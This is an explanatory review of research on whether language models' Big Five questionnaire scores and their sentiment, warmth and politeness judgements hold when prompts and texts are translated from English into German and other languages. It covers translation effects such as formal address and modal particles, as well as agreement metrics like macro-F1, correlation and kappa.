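# Do language models' personality and sentiment judgements hold when the prompt moves from English to German and other languages?

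## What it means for a judgement to hold across languages

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives, called the prompt. Psychologists and computer scientists give these models personality questionnaires, have them sort reviews into positive and negative, and ask them to grade how polite or warm a message sounds. They wrote most of these tests in English, but people also use the models in German, Japanese and Swahili. A company that picks a model for its German customer service based on an English test assumes that the result also holds in German.

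Some studies measure the model itself, recording how it describes itself in a questionnaire or how warm its answers to users are. Others use the model to rate a text's sentiment (how positive or negative it is), politeness or warmth. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these two settings from a third, in which the model plays a human subject, and argue that each needs its own standard of evaluation. Researchers can check a model's sentiment label for a German review against the judgement of German readers, but they have no correct answer for how agreeable a model is in German. Many studies combine the first two settings by having a second model, the judge model, score the first model's answers.

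### Questionnaires and sentiment labels

Most personality studies of models use the Big Five, traits that *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) describes as "consistent patterns of thought, behavior, and emotion". The five are openness (curiosity about ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). A questionnaire has several items for each trait, which are questions or statements such as "I feel for people who are having a hard time". The respondent rates each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If agreeing with an item indicates less of the trait, as with "Other people's problems bore me", the researcher subtracts the answer from 6. The trait score is the average across that trait's items.

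That score mixes the trait with answering habits. A model that tends to answer 4 regardless of the statement will look agreeable if most of the statements are friendly. *Machine individuality* (2026) separated the two in models' ratings of words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Once the analysis had set aside what all models shared and each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's own reactions to particular words made up 4.8 to 34.0 percent of the variation, depending on the scale.

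A model's tendency to give higher ratings may depend on the language. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that models often rated both excited and calm states as more ideal when prompted in English than in Chinese. The excitement ratings alone therefore don't establish that the models value excitement more in English.

Sentiment tests usually offer fixed classes. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) had a judge model label a text positive if it evaluates something favourably, negative if unfavourably, and neutral if it is purely factual or descriptive. The definitions were in English but the texts were in other languages, so it is unclear whether this counts as an English test or a foreign-language one.

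### The parts that can change language

It is a bit of both, because a test has several parts and a researcher can translate each of them separately:

- the instruction, which tells the model what to do;
- the rubric, which explains what each score stands for;
- the answer labels ("agree" or "stimme zu");
- the few-shot examples, solved cases in the prompt that show the model the task;
- the text under judgement;
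- the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers;
- the answer itself.

With two languages, seven parts allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which is too many to test in practice. *MEGA* (2023), an early multilingual comparison of models, already treated the language of the examples, of the prompt template and of the test text as separate choices. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) was more systematic. It divided the prompt into instruction, context (the material to work on), examples and output, and put each part either in English or in the other language, which makes 8 combinations without examples and 16 with them. In German question answering with GPT-3.5-turbo, the best combination scored 18 percent above the all-German prompt and 9 percent above the all-English one. Some of that margin comes from choosing the best combination after seeing the results, and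 the model is old. Still, the language of a component evidently can change a result.

In practice, the instruction language and the text language often differ. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a chat partner for medical training that scores each message for dominance and friendliness. The sample instructions in their paper are in English, but the 109 test messages from patients and doctors are in German. Three raters with a background in psychology supplied the human scores. A reader needs to be told both the instruction language and the text language to know what the test shows.

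The language of the instructions sometimes hardly affects a model's judgements. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had a native speaker translate their judge model's English instructions into Estonian, and the scores of Estonian dialogues changed by less than 0.05 points.

The language a model reasons in is easier to overlook than the language of the prompt, and it may matter more. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in either language, covering all four combinations. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, against 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. An ordinary test compares all-English with all-Chinese, so it cannot separate the two effects. The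 ratio between them comes from one language pair and may differ for German. The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model to be a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. This changed the model's role along with its language, so the researchers ran a separate control for style.

### Three causes of a score difference

Suppose one user asks a model in English, "Could you take another look at my report?", and another asks in German, "Könnten Sie sich meinen Bericht noch einmal ansehen?" A judge model scores the warmth of each reply from 1 to 5, giving the English reply a 4 and the German reply a 3.

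Perhaps the model behaved differently, writing "Of course, happy to!" in English and the equivalent of "Please send the report" in German. Most people will take the claim that a model is colder in German to mean this, and there is some reason to think that such changes extend to the model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the direction in one model's internal activity that separates its normal assistant manner from role-play, and repeated this in 31 languages. On a measure where 1 means an identical direction, similarity to English ran from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English extractions reached 0.969. The researchers acknowledge that no human had checked the translated prompts, so the translation could also explain the differences. They also used a judge model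 to select the role-play answers from which they computed the direction, though the pattern across languages held when they used all the answers.

Perhaps the translation changed the material. If the translator had written "Sehen Sie sich meinen Bericht noch einmal an", the content would be the same, but the English request would have become an order, and a brisk reply would suit it. The translator also has to choose between "Sie" and "du", a choice English does not require. The wording of the translation prompt alone can change the tone. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), participants rated how appropriate English emails were after a model had translated them into Japanese. The mean rating was 5.52 when the prompt just asked for a translation, 5.72 when it specified the audience and 5.83 when it gave fuller guidance. Both of the more detailed prompts differed significantly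 from the basic one, but not from each other.

Or the scorer may work differently in the two languages. The two replies may be equally warm to their own readers, but the judge model marks the German one down because it treats ordinary German directness as coldness. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) notes that a judge may differ between languages in competence, in calibration (how high it tends to score) and in cultural assumptions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes from earlier work that how well a model writes in a language does not predict how reliably it evaluates there. The obvious remedy is to check the judge against native speakers, but researchers often check it in the wrong language. A survey of 33 papers, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese whose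 developers compared it with human ratings only in English.

When a model is tested on how it judges texts, its own scores are the behaviour being studied. The doubt is then about the human labels, because German and English annotators may also draw the line between neutral and negative in different places.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice that models wrote in a user's language with advice they wrote in English after being told to act as a native speaker of that language. To check whether bad translations had caused the differences between the two, the researchers translated the prompts back into English and kept only those at least 0.95 similar to the original. In the remaining 4,015 of 7,200 cases, 131 of 144 differences still pointed the same way, so gross mistranslation is an unlikely explanation. A change of tone is harder to exclude with back-translation,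 because the formal "Könnten Sie" and the informal "Könntest du" both become "Could you" in English.

### How researchers put a number on agreement

Studies usually score sentiment classification with macro-F1. For the class "negative", precision is the share of texts the model labelled negative that are negative, and recall is the share of negative texts that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, is also called macro-F1, and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also notes that macro-F1 changes with the mix of classes. A German test set with more negative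 reviews than the English one can produce a different figure even if the model recognises each class just as well in German.

For scores on a scale, researchers mostly report Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two scores of each text, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The value is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line.

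Cohen's kappa measures whether two raters chose the same category:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) interprets kappa as the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The correction for chance can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with 80 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about 51 percent of cases by chance.

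### Order, level and category

An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. A judge model scores the warmth of four texts in English and in German translation, and a company accepts a text as "warm" if it scores 4 or higher.

| Text | English score | German score | Warm in English? | Warm in German? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| B | 3 | 2 | no | no |
| C | 4 | 3 | yes | no |
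| D | 5 | 4 | yes | yes |

The correlation is perfect (r = 1), and the score shift (the difference between the two averages) is −1. No text gets the same score in both languages, so exact agreement is zero, and kappa on the five-point scores is about −0.23, worse than chance. With the cut-off, two texts pass in English and one in German, and the yes-or-no verdicts agree on three of the four texts, which gives a kappa of 0.5. A researcher could truthfully report any of these numbers, but a reader who saw only the correlation would think that translation had changed nothing.

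Equal averages don't guarantee that a judgement holds across languages, and neither does a high correlation. If the German scores are reversed to 5, 4, 3, 2, the averages are identical and the score shift is zero, but the correlation is −1. Two texts still pass in each language, but the two that pass in German are the two that fail in English.

In research on human raters, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* separates consistency, where raters put faces in the same order, from absolute agreement, where they give the same scores. It notes that anyone selecting faces by a fixed score needs absolute agreement. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge model that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model's grades on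 German law exams with those of human graders and reported r = 0.76 and κ = 0.60. The level of the scores matters in these exams because a solution needs at least 4 points on a scale of 0 to 18 to pass.

The pattern also appears between languages. Chung and Freienthal had six models write customer-service dialogues from the same settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The judge model's average grammar scores put the six in the same order in all three languages, but the scores themselves differed. Mixtral, for example, averaged 1.63 in Estonian and 2.32 in Finnish. We can't tell from these scores alone whether Mixtral writes worse Estonian or the judge is harsher on Estonian. For coherence, the researchers report that the order did not hold, with rank correlations around zero. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's average coherence scores, which rank the six models almost identically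 in each language, so the grammar result is safer to rely on.

A claim that a judgement "transfers" to German is incomplete unless it specifies what stays the same. Someone choosing the warmest of several models for German users needs the order to hold. Someone claiming that a model is less agreeable in German than in English needs the level to hold and, strictly speaking, also needs measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way in both languages. A filter that blocks every message below a fixed politeness score depends on the category, and a one-point shift in scores can change which messages it blocks.

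## What translation does to the sentiment and politeness of a text

Researchers need to know how translation changed a text before they can say how a model judges it in German. English and German are closely related, and translation usually preserves the content of a sentence. Problems tend to come from small words that mark the writer's relationship to the reader.

### Three words for "you"

"Can you send me the file?" has three everyday translations:

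- "Kannst du mir die Datei schicken?" to a friend, a relative or a child;
- "Könnt ihr mir die Datei schicken?" to several such people;
- "Können Sie mir die Datei schicken?" to one or more people whom the speaker addresses formally.

The English "you" doesn't show whether German needs "du", "ihr" or "Sie". If an email opens with "Dear Dr. Weber", "Sie" is a safe choice, but a test sentence on its own has no greeting, so the translator guesses. Verbs and possessives change with that choice ("your file" becomes "deine Datei", "eure Datei" or "Ihre Datei"). A program that translates one sentence at a time may start with "Sie" and switch to "du" halfway through the text.

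The choice between "du" and "Sie" sets the formality of a text, not its politeness. "Sie" is polite to a bank customer, but it seems distant to an old friend who is used to "du".

Many other languages pose the same problem. For *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), a collection of voice-assistant commands, professional translators translated English sentences into 50 languages. Of the 51 languages in the collection, 21 have a familiar and a formal "you", eight have more than two levels, and seven drop the pronoun in polite speech.

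### "Mal" and "doch"

German speakers also soften what they say with modal particles, short words that add an attitude and hardly any content. "Warte!" (Wait!) is an order, while "Warte mal!" is closer to "Hang on a second". "Setzen Sie sich" (Sit down) can sound like an order, and adding "doch" makes it an invitation. "Komm doch mal vorbei" uses both particles and means roughly "Why don't you drop by some time?" English speakers create these effects with a different phrase each time, or with tone of voice.

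The teaching materials *German Modal Particles* (Vyatkina and Johnson, 2007) describe what the particles do instead of translating them, because English has no direct equivalents. They list "mal" and "doch" among the four that native speakers use most. According to the materials, "mal" appears only in sentences about the future, such as requests and announced intentions, and often with a modal verb or the subjunctive. One passage describes a sentence that lacks its particle as "choppy, harsh, unfriendly". That is too strong for many sentences ("Können Sie mir die Datei schicken?" is polite without one), but it fits a bare "Warte!".

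Someone translating from English can easily forget German particles such as "mal" and "doch", since no word in the English text corresponds to them. The translation is then correct but a little curter than the original. Adding "mal" everywhere would not fix this, because particles don't always soften a sentence. An irritated parent says "Jetzt hör mal zu!" for "Now listen!", and the "doch" in "Das habe ich dir doch gesagt" turns "I told you that" into a reproach.

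### How English and German speakers ask for things

Literal translation can also change the tone of indirect requests. "Would you mind closing the window?" becomes "Würde es Ihnen etwas ausmachen, das Fenster zu schließen?", which is correct German but sounds stiff between colleagues, perhaps even sarcastic. "Könntest du mal das Fenster zumachen?" is more natural. "I was wondering if you could look at this" translates even less well, because "Ich habe mich gefragt, ob Sie sich das ansehen könnten" reads at first like a report of the speaker's thoughts.

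In *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, Ogiermann (2009) described the same situation to speakers of English, German, Polish and Russian and collected the requests they would make. German speakers, like English speakers, used conventionally indirect requests more often than orders or any other type. An example is "Can you ...?", which is literally a question about ability. The languages differed in the words and grammatical forms that speakers used to soften the request. The study covered only one scenario, so the results could differ in other situations.

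*Mitigating strategies and politeness in German requests* (Ackermann, 2023) is a larger study of the German softeners. In an online survey, 578 native speakers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland produced 1,006 requests across two situations. One situation asked more of the other person, while social distance and power stayed the same. Ackermann reasoned that wording people used more often in the more demanding situation conveys extra politeness. This was mainly tentative forms, such as the subjunctive ("könntest" instead of "kannst") and words like "vielleicht" (perhaps), and several additions around the request, such as a reason for it. The survey had no English-speaking group, so it can't show how much English differs.

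Ackermann explains that the German "bitte" ("please") softens an order but can make a question about a large favour less polite, because it marks the question unmistakably as a request and leaves the other person less room to evade it. The subjunctive adds formality, which can be out of place between friends. A translator who writes "bitte" for every "please" and "könnte" for every "could" may therefore change how polite the text is.

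### Does sentiment survive translation?

The experiments below, on whole collections of translated texts, measured sentiment or emotion but not politeness, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (Chew, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) concluded that Google Translate preserves sentiment well enough for research, even on languages the researchers can't read. *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of Google's translations failed to preserve the emotion. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) found shifts in human translations as well.

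| Study | Texts | Translator | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues | tweets in 16 languages, including German | Google Translate, into English and back | accuracy of a word-list sentiment tool |
| Qian and colleagues | about 5,500 emotional posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblog | Google Translate of May 2022, into English | bilingual annotators' verdict on each post |
| Comstock and colleagues | Russian press conferences and three Russian novels | humans and Google Translate, into English | frequency and variety of sentiment words |

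Much of the conflict comes from the last column. Chew and colleagues used a tool that looks up each word of a tweet in a list of positive and negative words and adds up the results. They compared its classifications with existing human labels for the tweets in European languages. The tool was right on 65.17 percent of the original tweets and on 64.76 percent after they were translated into English and back.

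These totals can stay the same even when many individual labels change. If a tool that chooses between positive and negative gets 65 of 100 tweets right both before and after translation, up to 70 tweets could have changed their label, 35 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. The real number is presumably much smaller, but we can't work it out from the two accuracy figures. Accuracy also depends on the tool. It was 70.12 percent on the English versions, five points higher than on the originals, and Chew and colleagues suspect that this is because the English word list is longer.

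For the German tweets, for example, the tool's accuracy rose after translation into English and was still above its original level after translation back into German. But the researchers also represented each tweet as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. On average, a German tweet that had been translated into English and back lay farther from its original (0.110) than an original tweet lay from its nearest neighbour among the other tweets (0.094). So translation had noticeably changed the tweets' meaning, even though sentiment accuracy had not fallen.

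Qian and colleagues had two qualified translators compare the posts with their English versions. The translators found a major or critical error in 41.58 percent of cases. An error was critical if it changed the emotion to a very different or even opposite one. One writer complained of being in a very bad mood, which Google translated as "I'm in a good mood". The Chinese character for "good" can also mean "very", and the program had dropped the negation. The translators agreed fairly well on whether a post contained an error (kappa 0.67) but much less on how serious it was (0.37), so the overall error rate of one half is more reliable than the breakdown by severity.

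The texts differed as well. Qian and colleagues had removed all neutral posts, and the rest were full of swearing, abbreviations and slang in which writers swap characters for similar-sounding ones to get past the censors. Translation preserved joyful posts best. The researchers also mention an older study in which a sentiment tool did about equally well on originals and translations, but those texts were news articles in German, Russian and Spanish, a much easier case than angry Weibo posts.

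It is harder to say how much the language pair matters. In *Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content*, Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to pick out tweets whose emotion seemed to have changed in Google's translation, and native speakers checked samples of them. Mistranslation accounted for about 8 percent of the suspicious cases from Spanish to English, 27 percent from English to Spanish and 61 percent from English to Romanian. These percentages cover only flagged tweets, so they aren't error rates for all tweets. The classifier also worked only in English, so the researchers first had to translate the Romanian versions back, which may have added errors.

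Comstock and colleagues give a reason for caution about treating human translations as faithful and measuring programs against them. In press conferences that Russian presidents held at international summits, the Russian originals contained fewer emotional words than is normal for Russian texts. The official English translations and Google's were both close to the English norm, so the translations had apparently moved towards what is usual in the target language. Some of this shift may come from the norms themselves, since the researchers took the Russian one from media texts and the English one from Google's Ngrams corpus. In the novels, the human translators used a wider range of sentiment words than Google did, but the difference was statistically significant only for words of certainty and doubt.

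The three results are compatible, because average sentiment over thousands of ordinary tweets can stay the same while the sentiment of many individual emotional posts changes. Errors that cancel out are acceptable to someone who wants to know whether German customers are happier than Spanish ones, but not to someone who gives a judge model matched pairs of texts in English and German, because each bad translation produces a score difference that looks as if the model caused it.

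### Language models as translators

The Google Translate of 2021 or 2022 is now outdated, and general language models have overtaken many specialised translation systems. *Beyond Semantics* (Wiśniewski and Czudy, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led in several language pairs. Its own experiment used EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, three small models that run on a single graphics card. The models translated 7,386 English Reddit comments into German and four other languages and then back. A classifier trained on untranslated comments had to identify which of 22 emotions each one expressed.

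With EuroLLM, the best of the three, translating the text into German and back lowered the classifier's average F1 from 0.561 to 0.537. Anger fell most, from 0.568 to 0.486, and remorse fell from 0.545 to 0.477. Gratitude hardly changed (0.920 to 0.906), and optimism rose slightly. The losses come from two translations, and some of them may reflect wording that was new to the classifier rather than weaker emotion. A test set of complaints translated into German is still likely to lose more than a set of thank-you notes.

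Instructing the models to preserve emotion didn't help much. With a prompt to preserve the emotions, tone and intensity of the original, EuroLLM worded 35.3 percent of the comments translated through German differently, but its average loss over all five languages shrank by only 0.0006. The loss grew slightly for the other two models. In the experiment with Japanese emails described earlier, naming the audience in the prompt raised the ratings. This may be more useful for German too, because the model can then infer whether to write "du" or "Sie".

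In fiction the shifts look similarly small. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared Italian versions of passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Emotion words made up 33.3 percent of the words counted in the published human translation, 33.0 percent with GPT-3.5, 32.7 percent with GPT-4 and 31.4 percent with a Mistral model. But the versions diverged most in the passages with the strongest emotion, which the overall percentages don't show. The study also used two smaller systems to translate a million tokens (words and word pieces) of Italian science fiction into English. Both systematically produced too many emotion words, though the effect was modest.

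None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which probably do better. We can't tell from these experiments how much better they do on German tone.

A more encouraging result on German originals comes from Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. They used 7,969 snippets from parliamentary speeches and Facebook posts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which human coders had read in German and marked for whether they expressed anger. They translated the snippets into English with DeepL, then trained one ELECTRA classifier on the German texts and another on the translations. The German classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 and the English one 0.84.

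With only 200 test texts, a one-point difference means nothing, and the English classifier was a larger model, which could have made up for some loss in translation. Its training matters more, because it learned from translated texts with the German coders' labels and so could pick up how anger is expressed in DeepL's English. The classifier in the Reddit experiment was trained only on untranslated comments, and there anger fell by eight points. A model that is simply given a translated text and asked "Is this angry?" hasn't had such training either, so the near-tie doesn't guarantee that it would give the same answer in both languages.

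### Why quality scores miss a reversed feeling

Researchers often defend a translated test set with a high score from an automatic quality measure. These measures usually compare the translation program's output with a human reference translation. BLEU, for years the standard measure, counts the words and word sequences that the two share. Suppose a hotel guest writes "Der Service war nicht schlecht", the reference translation is "The service was not bad", and the program produces "The service was bad". All four words of the output appear in the reference, and so do two of its three word pairs. The missing word lowers the score, but BLEU gives "not" no more weight than any other word.

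More refined measures have the same weakness for different reasons. METEOR accepts synonyms but gives less weight to grammatical words such as "not". BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to words in context. Opposites such as "happiness" and "anger" occur in similar contexts, so their representations are similar.

*Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) gives real examples from Arabic tweets. A translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" still had a BERTScore of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. Another dropped the "not" from a sentence saying that God would not forgive a bomber. It scored 0.92 on METEOR, compared with 0.93 for a correct version.

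They then collected 300 translated tweets whose only error was in the sentiment, added 100 correct ones and had native speakers rate how well the sentiment had come across. The best of the three measures correlated with these ratings at 0.39, and BLEU at only 0.16. The researchers had picked difficult tweets, so the measures would look better on ordinary text. The three measures are also old, but COMET, a newer one, doesn't track emotion reliably either. In Wiśniewski and Czudy's results, EuroLLM's German round trip had the highest COMET score of the five languages (0.882, against 0.877 for Spanish), although German lost 2.4 points of emotion F1 and Spanish only 1.3. Both gaps are small.

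The remedy that Saadany and colleagues propose is to lower the quality score when the mismatched words differ in sentiment:

adjusted score = C × (1 − p), with p = |Sr − Sh| / 2

C is the score from any existing measure. Sr is the average sentiment, from −1 to 1, of the words that occur only in the reference, and Sh is the same for the words that occur only in the program's output. Both averages give more weight to strongly emotional words. With invented values of 0.8 for "happiness" and −0.7 for "anger", p would be 0.75 and the BERTScore of 0.85 would fall to about 0.21.

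The correction relies on a dictionary of sentiment values, so it can hardly account for politeness. "Du", "Sie" and the particle "mal" are neither positive nor negative. A German translation that addresses a stranger as "du" and leaves out every particle would lose a few points for mismatched words, about as many as one that used harmless synonyms.

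## Personality questionnaires given to models in several languages

Questionnaire items are mostly short first-person statements, so a German translator seldom has to choose between "du" and "Sie" or decide where to put a particle such as "mal". But a trait score may be based on only two or six items, so a slight change of meaning in one German item can shift it.

### GPT-3 in nine languages

Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, gave a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in ten languages to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They used published versions of the questionnaire instead of translating it themselves. GPT-3 gave no usable answers in Russian, and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean it often switched to English and gave no numbers. The researchers ended up with 695 completed questionnaires, including 239 in English, 80 in German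 and only 24 in Catalan.

GPT-3's agreeableness averaged 6.13 in English on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 0.05 points lower in German, which is not a significant difference, but 2.18 points lower in French, 2.45 in Chinese and 2.96 in Spanish. On the other four traits, GPT-3 scored slightly higher in German than in English, with differences ranging from 0.18 points for openness to 0.57 for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

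Romero and colleagues concluded that language models don't develop a consistent core personality, but the large drops in agreeableness are weak evidence for this. Each trait has only two items, one of them reverse-worded, so moving one answer from one end of the scale to the other changes the trait score by 3 points. A single misunderstood item could account for most of the drop in French, Chinese or Spanish. GPT-3 was also inconsistent within languages. After the reverse-worded item was rescored, its two answers for the same trait should have been nearly equal, but they differed by 1.58 points on average across all languages.

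### AIPsychoBench

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, using 21 questionnaires written for humans, with 777 items and 112 subscales (groups of items scored together). Besides personality, these cover subjects such as perfectionism, thinking styles and sources of self-worth. The team used Microsoft's translation service to translate the English items into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and two researchers checked samples of the translations. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then answered every item five times. GPT-4o also checked the answers and discarded those whose number didn't fit the accompanying explanation.

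For each subscale, the researchers calculated how far the score in another language deviated from the English one:

deviation = 100% × Σ(S_L − S_E) / (M × S_max)

S_L and S_E are an item's scores in the other language and in English, M is the number of items with valid answers in both, and S_max is the highest possible score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a deviation of 5 percent is a quarter of a point and 20 percent is a full point. Dividing by S_max makes the deviations look a little smaller than they are, because two scores on this scale can differ by at most 4 points, not 5.

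In 43 of the 112 subscales, the deviations ranged from 5 to 20.2 percent. The largest was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. One perfectionism score was about 9 percent higher in Chinese and Japanese, and extraversion was 8.2 percent higher in Russian. For German, Xie and colleagues highlight a deviation of −5.8 percent on the Life Orientation Test, which measures optimism; only Japanese was lower, at −6.4 percent.

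The 5.8 percent drop in the German optimism score could easily come from the translation of a single item. If the answers run from 1 to 5, the drop is 0.29 points. The test has six scored items, so a drop of a little under two points on one item would produce it, even if the other five stayed the same. One English item is "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". If the German version says "nach meinem Willen", the statement is about having one's will obeyed, and a model might reject or accept it for reasons unrelated to optimism. Sample checks don't reliably catch such a change, since the German sentence would be correct and close to the original. Xie and colleagues didn't test the translations on German speakers either, so they couldn't see whether any item drew unusual answers.

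Refusals complicate the comparison further. The models initially gave valid answers to only 70.12 percent of the items, so Xie and colleagues added an instruction that raised this to 90.40 percent. The instruction also changed the scores. Increases averaged 3.3 percent and decreases 2.1 percent, and 26 of the 112 subscales shifted by 4 percent or more. These shifts would cancel out if they were equal in both languages, but we can't assume that the instruction works the same way in German, because Xie and colleagues translated it too and report its side effects only for the original scales. A language deviation of 5 or 6 percent is not much larger than the shift this instruction caused in many subscales.

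The paper also gives no significance tests for its 112 × 7 = 784 comparisons with English, some of which would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The Arabic result is too large to dismiss as chance, and an effect of language on religious items is plausible. The German optimism result is weaker evidence, but it is a reason to repeat the test with a proper German version.

### Professional and machine translations of the same questionnaire

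In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a short form of the Eysenck questionnaire, which has 24 yes-or-no items and scores each of its four scales from 0 to 6. In five languages, none of them German, they used both the published version, which psychologists had adapted and tested on human respondents, and a new Google translation of the English items. The instructions stayed in English, so only the language of the items changed. GPT-4o completed each version 100 times.

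| Version | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| Spanish, published | 3.61 | 2.79 |
| Spanish, Google | 4.60 | 1.15 |
| Slovak, published | 4.45 | 2.47 |
| Slovak, Google | 4.15 | 2.66 |
| Turkish, published | 3.81 | 1.19 |
| Turkish, Google | 3.74 | 1.75 |

GPT-4o scores almost two points lower on neuroticism in Spanish than in English with the Google translation, but only 0.32 lower with the published version. Its Hebrew score also depends on the translation (2.70 in the published version, 1.29 in Google's). In Turkish, however, neuroticism is low in both versions, and in Slovak extraversion is high in both, so these shifts are harder to attribute to a bad translation.

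Amidei and colleagues describe the differences between published and Google translations as minimal and attribute the shifts in extraversion and neuroticism mainly to language. That seems to understate the effect of translation, since 10 of their 20 comparisons between a published version and its Google counterpart showed a significant difference. It seems fairer to say that language and translation both contribute, and that a researcher with only one translation can't tell which of them produced a particular shift. Even a published translation could cause a shift, because the psychologists who adapted it may have made an item easier or harder to agree with than the English one.

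### Forced choices, missing answers and a study in Russian

Scores may also shift because a model tends to give higher ratings in one language than in another. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having models rank statements in groups of three. The statements in each group came from different traits and were about equally flattering, so a model couldn't put them all at the top or pick the most flattering one. Four models were tested in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish and Arabic.

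The researchers showed each group of statements in all six possible orders and counted how often a model ranked the same pair the same way. A model that always did so would score 1, and one that merely copied the order on the page would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored between 0.915 in Arabic and 0.942 in Russian, and 0.923 in English. The older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.858 in English and 0.789 in Arabic. Low consistency in a language therefore seems to be mainly a problem of weaker models.

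A model's trait scores can be consistent within each language and still differ between languages. GPT-4o's scores varied least across languages and GPT-3.5-turbo's varied most. Some shifts appeared in more than one model. For example, both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on openness in French. Li and colleagues suggest that models pick up cultural characteristics from their training texts. But the wording of the questionnaire could also explain shared shifts, because the models answered the same French items, which came from an open-source website and had not been rigorously validated. If an item about imagination sounds childish in French, several models may rank it lower, which would look like a shared cultural trait.

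*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine more recent models in Chinese and English, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered seven questionnaires five times in each language. In Chinese, scores for extraversion, respect for authority and dominance tended to be higher, while scores for agreeableness, openness and emotional stability tended to be lower. The size of these shifts differed from model to model. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Chinese score therefore wouldn't make the two languages comparable.

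The models were still recognisable across languages. A classifier trained on the nine models' English answers identified the right model from Chinese answers in up to 78 percent of cases, and one trained on Chinese answers did so from English answers in up to 73 percent. Guessing would give 11 percent. When the training and test answers were in the same language, the best accuracy was about 84 percent.

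Even after up to five attempts per item, the models left 17.16 percent of the items unanswered in English and 9.48 percent in Chinese. All nine models left more items unanswered in English, including Kimi-K2, with 34.06 percent in English and 6.45 percent in Chinese. The missing answers were concentrated in items that ask for a self-description, such as those on extraversion and emotional stability, while items about dominance or harming others had very few.

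Unanswered items can shift a score even when no answer changes. For example, a model might rate four extraversion items 5, 5, 2 and 2 in Chinese, but in English rate the first two 5 and decline to answer the others. Shao and colleagues average only the items the model answered, so its extraversion score would be 3.5 in Chinese and 5 in English. Xie and colleagues avoid this by counting only items with valid answers in both languages, but this leaves out the items on which the languages differ most.

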